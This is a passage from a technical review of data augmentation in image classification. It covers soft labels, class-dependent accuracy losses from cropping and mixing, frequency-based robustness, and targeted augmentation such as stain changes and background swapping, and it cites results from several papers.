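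One remedy is to make the label less certain when the distortion is severe. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification*, first showed the problem with ordinary labels. Shifting CIFAR-100 images by up to 4 pixels in each direction gave ResNet-18 an error rate of 20.8%. Shifts of up to 16 pixels, which can leave only a quarter of the picture in view, raised the error by 2.2 points. They then set the probability assigned to the correct class to

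p = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − v)²,

where v is the visible fraction of the image and p₀ is the accuracy of guessing, 0.01 for 100 classes. An image that is half visible gets a label of about 75%, and one that is a quarter visible gets 44%. The shape of the curve imitates human vision, which copes well until about half of an object is hidden and then fails quickly.

With this formula and less weight on heavily cropped images, the error fell to 18.3%, even though some shifts were larger than before. The new method also drew most shifts from near the centre, but that change alone improved accuracy by only about 0.4 points. Label smoothing, which softens every label equally, gave an error of 19.5%. Adjusting each label to the severity of the crop therefore seems to matter, and wrong labels probably explain much of the original loss of accuracy.

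This reduces the reward for the shortcut of predicting "cow" from grass alone, but only when most of the picture is missing. If a shift removes a cow at the edge but keeps 75% of the picture, the label is still 94% cow, because v measures how much of the whole image is visible, regardless of where the cow is.

*Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) applied adaptive label smoothing to random erasing. Softer labels helped more as the erased areas became larger and more frequent, but the benefit shrank when training combined several augmentations, which limits the method's use with RandAugment.

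Wei and colleagues instead took soft labels from a second, already trained network, the teacher. The student network learns from both the original label and the teacher's prediction for the distorted image. With RandAugment on ImageNet, this raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy from 84.9% to 85.5%. The method could preserve a shortcut, though, because a teacher that relies on grass will confidently label a grass-only picture "cow".

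### When one distortion undoes the learning from another

Training on one distortion may also damage what a network learned from another. *Dealing with the Evil Twins* (Cho and Chunara, 2025) tested this by training a network on handwritten digits rotated by 45 degrees, retraining it on digits at a different angle, and testing it on the first angle again. Accuracy was 98.7% when the two angles were the same. It fell to 92.1% when they were 30 degrees apart, 62.4% at 50 degrees apart and 25.2% at 90 degrees apart.

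The proposed explanation for this is that gradients conflict, because two very different versions of an image can require opposite changes to the same parameter. The share of parameters whose two gradients had opposite signs rose from 26% when the angles matched to 34% when they differed by 90 degrees.

The experiment exaggerates the problem for RandAugment because it retrained the network on only the second angle, whereas RandAugment mixes all its distortions throughout training. Some conflict may remain, but these figures don't measure how much it lowers accuracy.

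To reduce forgetting, Cho and Chunara saved a copy of the network at intervals, then took the 80% of parameters that had changed most and averaged them with their saved values. They trained networks with RandAugment on photographs and tested them on paintings, cartoons and sketches. Averaging raised accuracy from 49.5% to 58.4%. Replaying stored augmented images, a more direct way to prevent forgetting, raised it only to 52.2%. Averaging parameters can improve accuracy for other reasons, so reduced forgetting may explain only a small part of the gain. The tests also used unfamiliar kinds of image, so they provide little evidence about accuracy on familiar kinds.

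### Finishing on clean images

A network trained on heavily distorted images is later used on normal ones, but this mismatch doesn't always reduce accuracy. Geiping and colleagues made an artificial task in which each of ten classes consisted of rotated versions of one photograph. Flips and crops improved accuracy even though they produced images that could never appear in the test set.

The mismatch can still leave room for improvement at the end of training. In *Data Augmentation Revisited*, He, Xie and colleagues (2019) trained networks with strong augmentation, then continued briefly with only crops and flips, for 50 more passes through the data on CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet. They also trained the ImageNet ResNet-50 networks further for object detection, which they scored by mean average precision, a measure that rewards both finding objects and labelling them correctly.

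| Task | Strong augmentation | Crops and flips only | Strong throughout | Strong, then mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | AutoAugment | 81.2% | 83.9% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | Mixup | 81.2% | 82.1% | 84.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | AutoAugment | 76.4% | 77.8% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Mixup | 76.4% | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| Object detection | AutoAugment | 72.0 | 70.5 | 73.1 |
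| Object detection | Mixup | 72.0 | 67.4 | 73.3 |

The extra training time doesn't seem to explain the gains. When He and colleagues extended AutoAugment training of a smaller network on CIFAR-100 from 400 to 1,000 passes, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 78.2%. Adding a final stage with mild augmentation after the longer training raised it to 80.4%.

The size of the gain varies between studies. Wei and colleagues also added 50 clean passes to AutoAugment training of a Wide-ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, and the error fell only from 17.1% to 16.8%. Using a teacher's soft labels during those passes reduced the error to 16.2%.

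An augmentation that greatly lowers accuracy when used throughout training can raise it slightly when stopped early. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues turned every CIFAR-10 training image upside down, which lowered accuracy by almost 50 points. When they did this only for the first third of training, the network finished slightly more accurate than the clean baseline.

He et al. argue that strong augmentation makes networks concentrate on major features and lose minor ones, and that finishing training with mild augmentation restores the minor ones. They suggest that location is one such minor feature, which would explain why strong augmentation hurt object detection until they added the mild final stage.

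If a few final passes on mildly altered images can restore sensitivity to location, they might also restore sensitivity to a shortcut such as a watermark in a fixed corner. But a network that already classifies nearly all the clean images correctly gets little training signal to learn a new cue. None of these studies measured reliance on shortcuts before and after the final passes, so their effect on the defence is unknown.

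### When fine texture is the signal

Some operations that are harmless for photographs destroy the core feature in other kinds of image. One example is images of laser speckle, the grainy pattern that appears when laser light reflects off a rough surface. The pattern's fine structure depends on the material, so a laser cutter can use it to distinguish materials such as wood and plastic.

Salem and Diab (2026), in *Structural Preservation Governs Data Augmentation in Deep Learning-Based Laser Speckle Material Classification*, trained 120 networks to recognise 30 materials from laser speckle images. They compared 20 augmentation policies on two architectures, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, with three random seeds for each combination. They measured macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights every class equally.

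All three strengths of blur reduced the score below 0.11 on both architectures. Noise added independently to each pixel kept EfficientNet-B0's score at about 0.23 or lower. Random crops were among the best policies for that network, and rotation had no significant effect. Noise that varied smoothly between neighbouring pixels was associated with higher scores.

Salem and Diab conclude that preserving the structure of the speckle matters more than how much the augmentation changes the image. The results for blur are clear from the scores themselves, but the estimated benefit of smooth noise is less certain because it comes from a regression with six augmentation settings and only 20 policies per architecture.

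The test images also came from the same physical samples as the training images, so a network could have learned to identify individual pieces of material. Some of the fine detail that blur removed may therefore have been a shortcut, and testing on new pieces would show whether it was.

A model can still use the outline to recognise a cow in a blurred photograph, but a blurred speckle image has no outline. RandAugment's sharpness operation can blur images as well as sharpen them, so its standard list of operations may be unsuitable for speckle images at any strength.

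### Setting the strength automatically

Recent methods try to adjust the strength to the network or the image. *Sample-aware RandAugment* (2025) sets the magnitude for each image based on how closely the network's prediction for the original image matches the label. *Ctrl-A* (2026) sets a separate strength for each operation. It tests the network on 1,000 images distorted at ten strengths, then estimates the strength at which accuracy falls to a chosen fraction of clean accuracy. If clean accuracy is 90% and the fraction is 0.8, the target accuracy is 72%.

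This criterion is similar to affinity and has the same weakness against shortcuts. For example, it would keep colour changes mild for a network that relies on the colour of grass. Measuring accuracy on images where the shortcut and the label disagree would avoid this problem, but developers can collect such images only if they already know what the shortcut is.

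## Which classes lose accuracy under strong augmentation

The augmentation strength that gives the highest average accuracy can reduce accuracy on some classes. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with random resized crops. They lowered the smallest permitted crop from the whole image to 8% of it, and averaged the results of 20 networks at each setting. Average accuracy rose, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%.

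Such losses can carry over to other tasks. Balestriero and colleagues froze the trained networks and fitted only a new linear classifier for iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs in 10,000 classes. Strong cropping during ImageNet training lowered accuracy on one of these classes from 70% to 30%. This is an extreme case, but people who choose a pretrained network by its average accuracy would not notice the drop.

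### How many classes lose accuracy

Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, trained five ResNet-18 networks with random resized crops and five with centre crops, and compared all 25 pairs. Random crops raised average accuracy from 63.5% to about 70%, but an average of 12.3% of classes per pair did worse with them. Accuracy fell by 22 points for "cassette player" and by 21 for "maillot", a kind of swimsuit.

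The 12.3% figure counts every decrease, however small, so some of it is chance variation between two networks. Only 17 of the 1,000 classes did worse in more than 70% of the pairs. Bouchacourt and colleagues found no pattern in which classes these were.

Balestriero and colleagues tested the hypothesis that cropping raises accuracy separately for each class. At 95% confidence, they could reject it for 4.5% of classes. This is weak evidence, because the test would reject it for about 5% of classes by chance if cropping had no effect. The result at 99% confidence is more convincing, because they could reject it for 2.6% of classes, compared with the 1% expected by chance. The share at 95% confidence was lower for other architectures, at 1.0% for a vision transformer and 0.1% for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network.

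### Counting every correct label

ImageNet gives each picture a single label, even if the picture shows several objects or two class names fit the same object. A network can therefore lose accuracy by giving a different but equally correct answer. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues checked how often this happens, using a revised set of labels for the validation images. Human annotators had made these labels by reviewing suggestions from several models. An image can have several of these labels, and a prediction counts as correct if it matches any of them.

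Researchers trained ten ResNet-50 networks at each of ten cropping strengths. They measured each class's loss as its best accuracy at any strength minus its accuracy at the usual setting, which allows crops as small as 8% of the image area. With the original labels, 83 classes lost more than 4 points. With the revised labels, only 37 did, and no class lost more than 11 points. The 50 classes with the largest losses under the original labels lost an average of 5 points under those labels and 1 point under the revised ones.

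Even the revised figures may slightly overstate the harm, because choosing the best of ten strengths favours lucky results, and getting just two more validation images wrong lowers accuracy by 4 points.

With the original labels, accuracy on the "barn spider" class fell from 63% to 47%, but with the revised labels it was highest under the strongest cropping. The fall seems to reflect ambiguous or wrong labels, and does not show that the network became worse at recognising these spiders.

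The three studies also measured different losses for this class:

| Study | Network | Setting compared with crops down to 8% | Image width in training and testing | Loss for "barn spider" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balestriero and colleagues | ResNet-50 | No cropping | 160 to 192 pixels, then 256 | 22 points |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Crops down to 70% | 176 pixels, then 224 | 16 points |
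| Bouchacourt and colleagues | ResNet-18 | Centre crops | 224 pixels for both | 7.7 points |

The last figure averages only the pairs of networks in which the class did worse, which were 80% of all pairs. Image width can matter because random crops enlarge objects in training, and a larger test image partly compensates for this. None of the papers tested which difference in method matters most.

### Why crops of cars lower accuracy on wheels

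Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the remaining losses to overlap between classes. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel and look much like a picture from the class "wheel", but its training label is still "car". The network therefore learns to classify some pictures of wheels as "car", which lowers accuracy on "wheel".

A network minimises its training error by giving an ambiguous view the label that most often accompanies it. Suppose each pass through the data produces 500 close-ups of wheels from the class "wheel" and 600 from pictures of cars. The best answer for a close-up is then "car", even though it is wrong for every picture in the class "wheel".

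This would put classes with fewer training images at a disadvantage, and the results are consistent with this. Most ImageNet classes have 1,300 training images, but 104 have fewer. Of those 104, 21% were among the most affected classes, compared with at most 10% of all classes.

*An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* describes a similar overlap in training without labels. With moderate cropping, 96.4% of the links between similar views joined images of the same class, and accuracy was 75%. With very strong cropping, most links joined images of different classes, and accuracy was far lower.

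Kirichenko and colleagues took the class confusions that increased most with cropping and sorted them into four types. They left out animals, whose labels are especially unreliable. About 53% of the confusions were between classes that differ only in small details, 21% between objects that often appear together, 16% between classes with nearly the same meaning and 10% between unrelated classes. In the table, label overlap is the share of one class's images that also carry the other class's label.

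| Class that lost accuracy | Increasingly mistaken for | Increase in this error | Label overlap | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbag | Purse | 12.8 points | 10% | Finely distinguished |
| Academic gown | Mortarboard | 18.4 points | 72% | Often appear together |
| Sunglass | Sunglasses | 13.0 points | 87% | Nearly the same meaning |
| Bath towel | Pillow | 4.4 points | 0% | Unrelated |

The drop in accuracy on "sunglass" does little harm. Strong cropping made networks favour the label "sunglasses", so accuracy fell on "sunglass" and rose on "sunglasses". Networks trained on ImageNet can often tell the two classes apart better than chance, which Kirichenko and colleagues attribute to quirks of the data and labelling. Such quirks are shortcuts, so high accuracy on both classes would not show that a network recognises the objects better.

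Objects that appear together matter more for shortcuts. Many pictures of mortarboards, the square caps worn at graduations, also show a gown, and a crop may contain only the gown. Training on such crops teaches the network that a gown indicates "mortarboard", much as cropping taught networks to associate webs with spiders in Shah and colleagues' experiment. Kirichenko and colleagues give the opposite example, in which a network labels a lone mortarboard "academic gown", but in their figures this error was 7 points less common under the strongest cropping than at its peak.

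### Which classes need weaker augmentation

An obvious remedy is to stop cropping the classes that cropping harms, and Balestriero and colleagues had reason to expect this to work. In their tests, pretrained networks could still recognise some classes from 8% of the picture, but accuracy on others began to fall once about half was missing. They also proved that a network that fits its training data perfectly must be biased if the augmentation changes an image's correct label.

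Balestriero and colleagues used random crops only for classes whose accuracy improved with cropping. The other classes still lost accuracy at about the same rate as before. They suggest that augmentation regularises the whole network, so exempting 1% to 5% of the classes changes little. Bouchacourt and colleagues had also tried choosing augmentations class by class, without a significant gain.

The overlap between classes gives a more specific explanation. Leaving pictures of wheels uncropped does nothing about the crops of cars that look like wheels. It may even make matters worse, because the network then sees fewer close-ups with the label "wheel" and just as many with the label "car". The remedy is to weaken the augmentation of cars. Kirichenko and colleagues did this as follows:

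1. Train networks at a range of cropping strengths.
2. For each class, count the false positives, which are images of other classes that the network assigns to it.
3. Select the classes whose false positives increase most under the strongest cropping. "Car" would be one of them in the example.
4. For each selected class, find the strength that gives the fewest false positives and missed images in total.
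5. Train a new network with these strengths, and keep the strongest cropping for all other classes.

The table gives accuracy with the original labels.

| Cropping policy | All classes | 50 most affected classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down to 8% for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Down to 60% for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| None for the harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
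| Weaker for 10 classes with more false positives | 76.7% | 55.0% | 77.8% |
| Weaker for 50 classes with more false positives | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

Weakening the crops for 50 classes raised accuracy on the most affected ones by 2.4 points (the paper reports 2.5) and lowered the overall average by only 0.1. Milder cropping for every class would have raised accuracy on the most affected classes by slightly more than twice as much. Exempting the harmed classes lowered their accuracy by almost 11 points. With the revised labels, weakening the crops for 30 classes raised accuracy on the most affected ones from 70.7% to 72.3%.

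The gain may be somewhat overstated, because Kirichenko and colleagues chose the augmentation strengths and measured the result on the same validation images. The method also takes a lot of compute, since it requires training networks at several strengths first.

Kirichenko and colleagues tried weakening the crops for ten classes in a finished network and training it for five more passes, but accuracy on the most affected classes fell from 53.9% to 53.4%. They suspect the network had already memorised the training images. The result also fits the earlier evidence that augmentation acts mainly while a network is learning its features.

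### Losses from RandAugment, colour changes and Mixup

RandAugment, like cropping, can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on some classes. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small vision transformer with crops down to 10% and varied only the magnitude of RandAugment, from 1 to 9, which isolates its effect better than most comparisons between models do. At magnitude 9, average accuracy was about 0.5 points higher, but a minority of classes lost about 4 points. Magnitudes above 9 lowered the average considerably.

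RandAugment often increased confusion between classes that differ in colour or texture, which many of its operations change. Kirichenko and colleagues do not report how large the 4-point accuracy loss would be with revised labels, so ambiguous labels may explain part of it.

They also added mild colour changes to half of the training images for a ResNet-50. Average accuracy rose by 0.1 points and most classes improved, but many lost accuracy. Stronger colour changes lowered the average. With Mixup on CIFAR-100, average accuracy rose from 78.1% to 78.5%, which is no more than the variation between runs. The additional confusions were mostly between closely related classes.

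In *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Lee, Lee and Kim (2023) studied mixing augmentations in more detail. On CIFAR-100, Mixup raised a ResNet's accuracy on "beetle" by 7.3 points and lowered it on "dolphin" by 6.7 points. They then tried their own method, DropMix, which leaves a random share of the training data unmixed. The ImageNet results below are for ResNet-50, with class accuracies averaged over five networks.

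| Training | Average accuracy | Classes that lost accuracy | Average loss in those classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 76.9% | – | – |
| Mixup | 77.8% | 332 | 2.2 points |
| Mixup with 10% unmixed | 77.9% | 316 | 2.1 points |
| CutMix | 78.5% | 225 | 2.0 points |
| CutMix with 10% unmixed | 78.7% | 187 | 2.0 points |

These counts include very small losses, so they can't be compared with the 83 classes that lost more than 4 points from cropping. DropMix made little difference on ImageNet but helped more on CIFAR-100. For a small network trained with Mixup, leaving 40% of the data unmixed reduced the number of classes that lost accuracy from 32 to 21 and their average loss from 4.0 points to 1.6. It also raised average accuracy from 75.2% to 76.0%. DropMix can be used without knowing which classes are at risk, unlike the policy for cars and wheels.

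Lee and colleagues suggest that mixing images removes the identifying features of some classes sooner than those of others. When they blended images at increasing strength and ran them through a pretrained network, evidence for the classes that Mixup harms usually disappeared faster.

### Smaller datasets and other architectures

In *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, Angelakis and Rass (2024) found large differences between classes on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained ResNet-50 on random crops and gradually reduced the width and height of the crops. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy on "sandal" peaked at 99.4% when the crops were 36% narrower and shorter than the originals. Accuracy on "coat" started falling from 86% when the reduction reached 10%, and was near zero at 43%.

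This collapse is larger than random resized crop would cause. The experiment used a single crop size at each setting, so at a reduction of 43% every crop contained only about a third of the picture. Random resized crop also includes views of nearly the whole image.

The rapid fall in accuracy for "coat" began at a reduction of 30% with a Swin transformer, a type of vision transformer, compared with 23% for ResNet-50. But in the experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues, cropping harmed a similar set of ImageNet classes in a vision transformer and in ResNet-50. Weakening the crops for ten classes raised the transformer's accuracy on the most affected classes from 52.3% to 55.5%.

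### Differences between classes without augmentation

Classes also differ in accuracy for reasons unrelated to augmentation. Balestriero and colleagues found similar losses when they varied weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. In their test at 95% confidence, weight decay did not help 30.3% of classes with ResNet-50, compared with 4.5% for cropping.

In *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation*, Jiang, Ban and Weng (2024) argue that such differences are a general result of maximising average accuracy. In their experiments with ordinary training, cropping narrowed the gap between the best and worst ImageNet classes by 3.0 points. On four smaller datasets, it widened the gap by 0.5 to 1.0 points, which is within the variation they report. Cropping can therefore harm some classes, such as "wheel", while helping many of those with the lowest accuracy.

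Their own method keeps the same augmentation but, after each pass through the data, gives more weight to classes with low training accuracy, up to a limit that prevents the worst class from dominating training. On CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy on the worst tenth of classes from 53.6% to 56.4% and left the average about the same. On ImageNet, accuracy on the worst tenth rose only from 35.9% to 36.7%, and the average fell from 70.3% to 69.6%. With the revised ImageNet labels, the gain for the worst tenth was just 0.2 points.

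## Tests on changed images, and comparison with augmentation aimed at one shortcut

The class accuracies so far were measured on test photographs much like the training ones. In use, images may be blurred or noisy, or come from places not represented in the training data. Random augmentation often helps with blurred or noisy images but much less with images from new places. In direct comparisons, augmentation designed for a known shortcut has usually done better than random augmentation.

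Testing a network on damaged images reveals little about whether it relies on shortcuts. Noise or fog makes a cow harder to see but doesn't remove the grass around it, so a network that uses grass to recognise cows can still do well. Photographs from a new place are a better test because the background may change.

### The frequency account

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are the broad waves that form gradual changes, such as from sky to ground, and high frequencies are the fine waves that form details such as fur or grain. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) used frequencies to explain why an augmentation can make a model more robust to one kind of image damage and less robust to another.

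They trained Wide-ResNets on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 simulated corruptions to the test images at five severities. They trained one network with random noise on every pixel and another with AutoAugment. They removed AutoAugment's brightness and contrast operations because the benchmark includes those two corruptions. For the last column of the table, they left out each corruption in turn, trained a separate network on the others, and tested it on the one left out.

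| Test images | Standard training | Noise in training | AutoAugment | Trained on the other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 96.9% | 95.5% |
| Shot noise (as in low light) | 67.7% | 92.3% | 78.3% | 93.4% |
| Impulse noise (scattered extreme pixels) | 54.3% | 83.1% | 85.6% | 90.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 88.4% | 94.5% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 70.7% | 93.7% |
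| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Changed contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 86.1% | – |

Training with noise raised accuracy on shot noise by 25 points but lowered it by 18 on fog and 25 on changed contrast. According to Yin and colleagues, this training makes a network rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns. That helps when the corruption mostly affects high frequencies, as with noise and many kinds of blur, but lowers accuracy on fog and contrast changes, which mostly affect the low frequencies the network now depends on more.

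A more direct test supports this. When Yin and colleagues added noise only at the lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the network trained with noise. With high-frequency noise, the network trained with noise made fewer errors.

The account works less well in the other direction. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same strength as fog at every frequency, and accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Matching the frequencies of a corruption is therefore not enough to protect against it. Yin and colleagues suggest that low frequencies are harder to ignore because they carry most of the content of natural images.

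Networks can also use frequencies that people hardly notice. In the same paper, a network was more than 50% accurate when trained and tested on ImageNet pictures that kept only very fine detail, although the pictures looked almost blank. Some shortcuts may lie in such frequencies, and a developer would not find them by looking at the training images.

### Operations that resemble the test

AutoAugment improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation. Part of this gain probably comes from operations that resemble the corruptions. In the 13 cases that Yin and colleagues could compare, AutoAugment did better than training on the other corruptions only for brightness, contrast and fog. All three change the tone of the picture, as do several of AutoAugment's usual operations besides brightness and contrast, such as equalize and solarize.

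The resemblance between AutoAugment's operations and the test corruptions cannot explain all of the gains, however. AutoAugment raised accuracy on images with impulse noise by 31 points, even though it has no operation that adds noise to single pixels. RandAugment uses nearly the same operations, so its results may be similar, but Yin and colleagues did not test it.

The training augmentations resemble the test disturbances much more closely in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022). AugMix made a network less sensitive to disturbances at some middle and high frequencies, and adding single-frequency wave patterns to its operations reduced sensitivity at all frequencies. But the test disturbances were also single-frequency wave patterns.

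Images with real damage are a fairer test than images with simulated damage. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) collected 1,000 photographs that were blurry when taken. AugMix raised ResNet-50's accuracy by about 11 points on simulated blur but by only 4.3 points on these photographs. Methods that helped with simulated blur also helped with real blur, so the simulated test is useful for predicting whether a method will help but may exaggerate how much.

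### New styles, cameras and countries

Basart and colleagues also built three test collections that vary something other than image quality. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. The second contains Google Street View images of shopfronts, with training images from the United States, Canada and Mexico. The third contains photos of clothing at different sizes and angles and with different parts hidden.

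The table compares ResNet-50 with and without two augmentations. DeepAugment, which the paper introduced, passes each picture through an image-processing network with randomly altered weights. The clothing scores are mean average precision, and the other scores are accuracies.

| Test images | No added augmentation | AugMix | DeepAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated blur | 35% | 46% | 45% |
| Real blurry photographs | 41.3% | 45.6% | 45.8% |
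| Ordinary photographs of the 200 classes | 92.1% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Renditions of the 200 classes | 36.1% | 41.1% | 42.2% |
| Shopfronts, same countries and camera | 72.8% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| Shopfronts, older camera | 71.4% | 72.0% | 68.8% |
| Shopfronts in France | 43.3% | 44.6% | 40.9% |
| Clothing, familiar conditions | 77.6 | 80.4 | 79.7 |
| Clothing, changed conditions | 55.1 | 57.3 | 56.3 |

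Each augmentation alone closed about a tenth of the accuracy gap between renditions and ordinary photographs, and using both raised accuracy on renditions to 46.8%. ResNet-152, a larger network without the added augmentation, scored 41.3%, about the same as ResNet-50 with AugMix.

On French shopfronts, AugMix raised the score by 1.3 points and DeepAugment lowered it by 2.4. French shopfronts differ from American ones in architecture and design, and none of the augmentation operations can reproduce those differences. On clothing, scores rose no more under changed conditions than under familiar ones. None of the methods tested, including larger networks and more pretraining, helped consistently across all the datasets.

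Basart and colleagues also used ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they are difficult for ResNet-50. Simple shortcuts seldom give the right answer on these photographs, and augmentation usually made little difference. This suggests that augmentation's gains elsewhere do not come mainly from reducing reliance on shortcuts, although the photographs may also be difficult for other reasons.

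Results can be hard to interpret even when the new photographs are similar to the originals. According to Basart and colleagues, networks lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a test set made by repeating the process used to collect ImageNet's validation images. Other researchers used ImageNetV2 to argue that augmentation does not help with natural changes. A later analysis attributed much of the drop to bias in how the new set was built, and estimated a drop of 3.6 points after correcting for that bias.

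### Wildlife cameras and tumour slides

The best direct comparison of RandAugment with targeted augmentation comes from Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*. They used two kinds of image in which shortcuts arise from the place where the picture was taken:

- **Wildlife cameras.** The task is to identify the animal. Each of the 243 training cameras stays in one place, so all its pictures have nearly the same background, and a network may learn that a particular pair of trees means "elephant".
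- **Tumour slides.** The task is to detect tumours in stained tissue. The slides come from three training hospitals, whose stains differ in colour, and in the training data these colours are linked to the label.

For the camera pictures, Gao and colleagues pasted each animal onto a background from another camera that had also photographed its species. For the slides, they randomly changed the intensity of the two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin, which leaves the shape of the cells intact. They tested all the networks on images from cameras or hospitals that were not in the training data.

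| Training | New cameras (macro F1, 0 to 100) | New hospitals (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2 | 65.2% |
| Mixup | 28.9 | 69.4% |
| CutMix | 28.4 | 60.9% |
| Cutout | 32.6 | – |
| RandAugment | 33.3 | 75.3% |
| Targeted augmentation | 36.5 | 90.5% |

RandAugment was the best of the random and mixing augmentations on both tasks. Its gain was about half the targeted method's on the cameras and 40% of it on the slides. Its colour operations also alter the stain, which may explain much of its 10-point gain on the slides. But they change the ordinary colour channels rather than the two dyes, and RandAugment also shears and rotates the cells.

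The test setup on slides gives the targeted method a slight advantage, because Gao and colleagues tuned the strength of the stain changes, while the settings listed for RandAugment cover only the number of operations, one or two. A stronger version of RandAugment might have done better, but it would have needed to gain 15 points to match the targeted method.

The camera method deliberately keeps some of the background because habitat helps to identify an animal that is blurred or half hidden. Elephants, for example, live in savannas and not in Guatemalan forests. Habitat is a shortcut by the usual definition, since it does not define the species, but it still helps at a new camera. When Gao and colleagues pasted animals onto backgrounds from all cameras, including habitats where the species had not appeared, the score fell from 36.5 to 34.7, which was still above RandAugment's 33.3.

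### Why more images from the same sites do not help

Gao and colleagues explain the difference with a linear model. Suppose many features vary between sites, but only a few of them, such as habitat, help predict the label at new sites. With fewer training sites than features, some useless features will match the label by chance. Adding images from the same sites does not remove these matches.

Let C be the extra error at new sites of a model that ignores every feature that varies between sites, including the useful ones. Without augmentation, and with D training sites, the expected extra error is at least

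C × (1 − D/p).

Augmentation that changes only features unrelated to the site, such as which way the animal faces, does not change this limit. Targeted augmentation randomises the useless site features, so the model needs to learn only the few useful ones. The model's extra error then shrinks roughly in proportion to (log D)/D.

In the paper's simulation, 5 of the site features are useful and 500 are useless, and the variance between sites is ten times the variance within a site. With 250 sites, the formula gives an extra error of at least 50% of C without augmentation. With targeted augmentation, the corresponding bound puts the extra error at no more than about 3.4% of C. Randomising all the site features would give an extra error of exactly C, regardless of the number of sites.

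These results assume an unlimited number of images per site. In simulations with 5,000 images in total, augmentation unrelated to the site also helped, because it kept the model from memorising individual examples. RandAugment does not fit the theory neatly because its colour operations can change a site feature such as stain.

A stronger pretrained network can reduce the need for targeted augmentation. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model on the same tasks. Without augmentation, it reached 96.0% accuracy on slides from new hospitals, compared with 90.5% for a smaller network trained from scratch with stain changes. Adding the stain changes raised CLIP's accuracy to 97.1%, and pasting animals onto new backgrounds raised its camera score from 43.5 to 45.5.

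### Swapping backgrounds automatically

Pasting animals onto new backgrounds requires their outlines. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, reduce this work with a method called AutoBackSwap:

1. Divide a few hundred training images into a 16×16 grid and mark the squares that contain the object. For Waterbirds, one person labelled 287 images in just over four hours.
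2. Train a small network on these labels and use it to find the object in every training image.
3. Cut out the objects and fill the holes in the backgrounds with an image-generating network.
4. During training, rotate, resize and shift each object at random and paste it onto a background taken from a randomly chosen class.

Because the backgrounds come equally from all classes, they no longer predict the label. The method does not need a label for each background, and drawing backgrounds from the whole dataset worked nearly as well. Filling the holes with the image's average colour was only about two points worse than filling them with generated content.

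Roder and Schweighofer compared AutoBackSwap with a heavy-augmentation baseline that used Mixup, CutMix and colour changes. They tested ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and on two sets of generated pictures, one of four dog breeds and one of four kinds of vehicle. In one version of Waterbirds, they removed every training picture whose bird and background did not match. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

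| Test | Standard training | Heavy augmentation | AutoBackSwap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 74.3% | over 92% |
| Waterbirds, no mismatched training pictures | 33.4% | 15.9% | 92.2% |
| Dogs, one main background per breed, easy | 89.1% | 31.6% | 88.9% |
| Dogs, one main background per breed, medium | 34.5% | 11.3% | 72.5% |
| Dogs, two backgrounds per breed, medium | 50.7% | 28.5% | 78.0% |
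| Vehicles | 9.5% | 2.1% | 87.2% |

Heavy augmentation never helped in these tests and often made results much worse. Roder and Schweighofer suspect that it strengthened reliance on the background. On Waterbirds, validation accuracy was similar to standard training, so a failure to learn does not explain the worse results. On the vehicles, overall accuracy was 11.8%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. This would happen if the network relied on backgrounds that now matched the wrong class.

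CutMix had the same effect on UrbanCars and may be responsible here too, but Roder and Schweighofer did not test the three parts separately or include RandAugment. Their result is a warning about mixing augmentations more than about random augmentation in general.

Background swapping does not address shortcuts within the object, as Roder and Schweighofer warn of their own method. If a watermark lies across a cardboard box, the method cuts it out with the box and pastes both onto the new background, so the watermark stays linked to "carton". A watermark in an empty corner would stay with the old background and lose its link to the label. Removing one shortcut can also strengthen another, as the benchmarks with several shortcuts showed.

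### Counterfactual images

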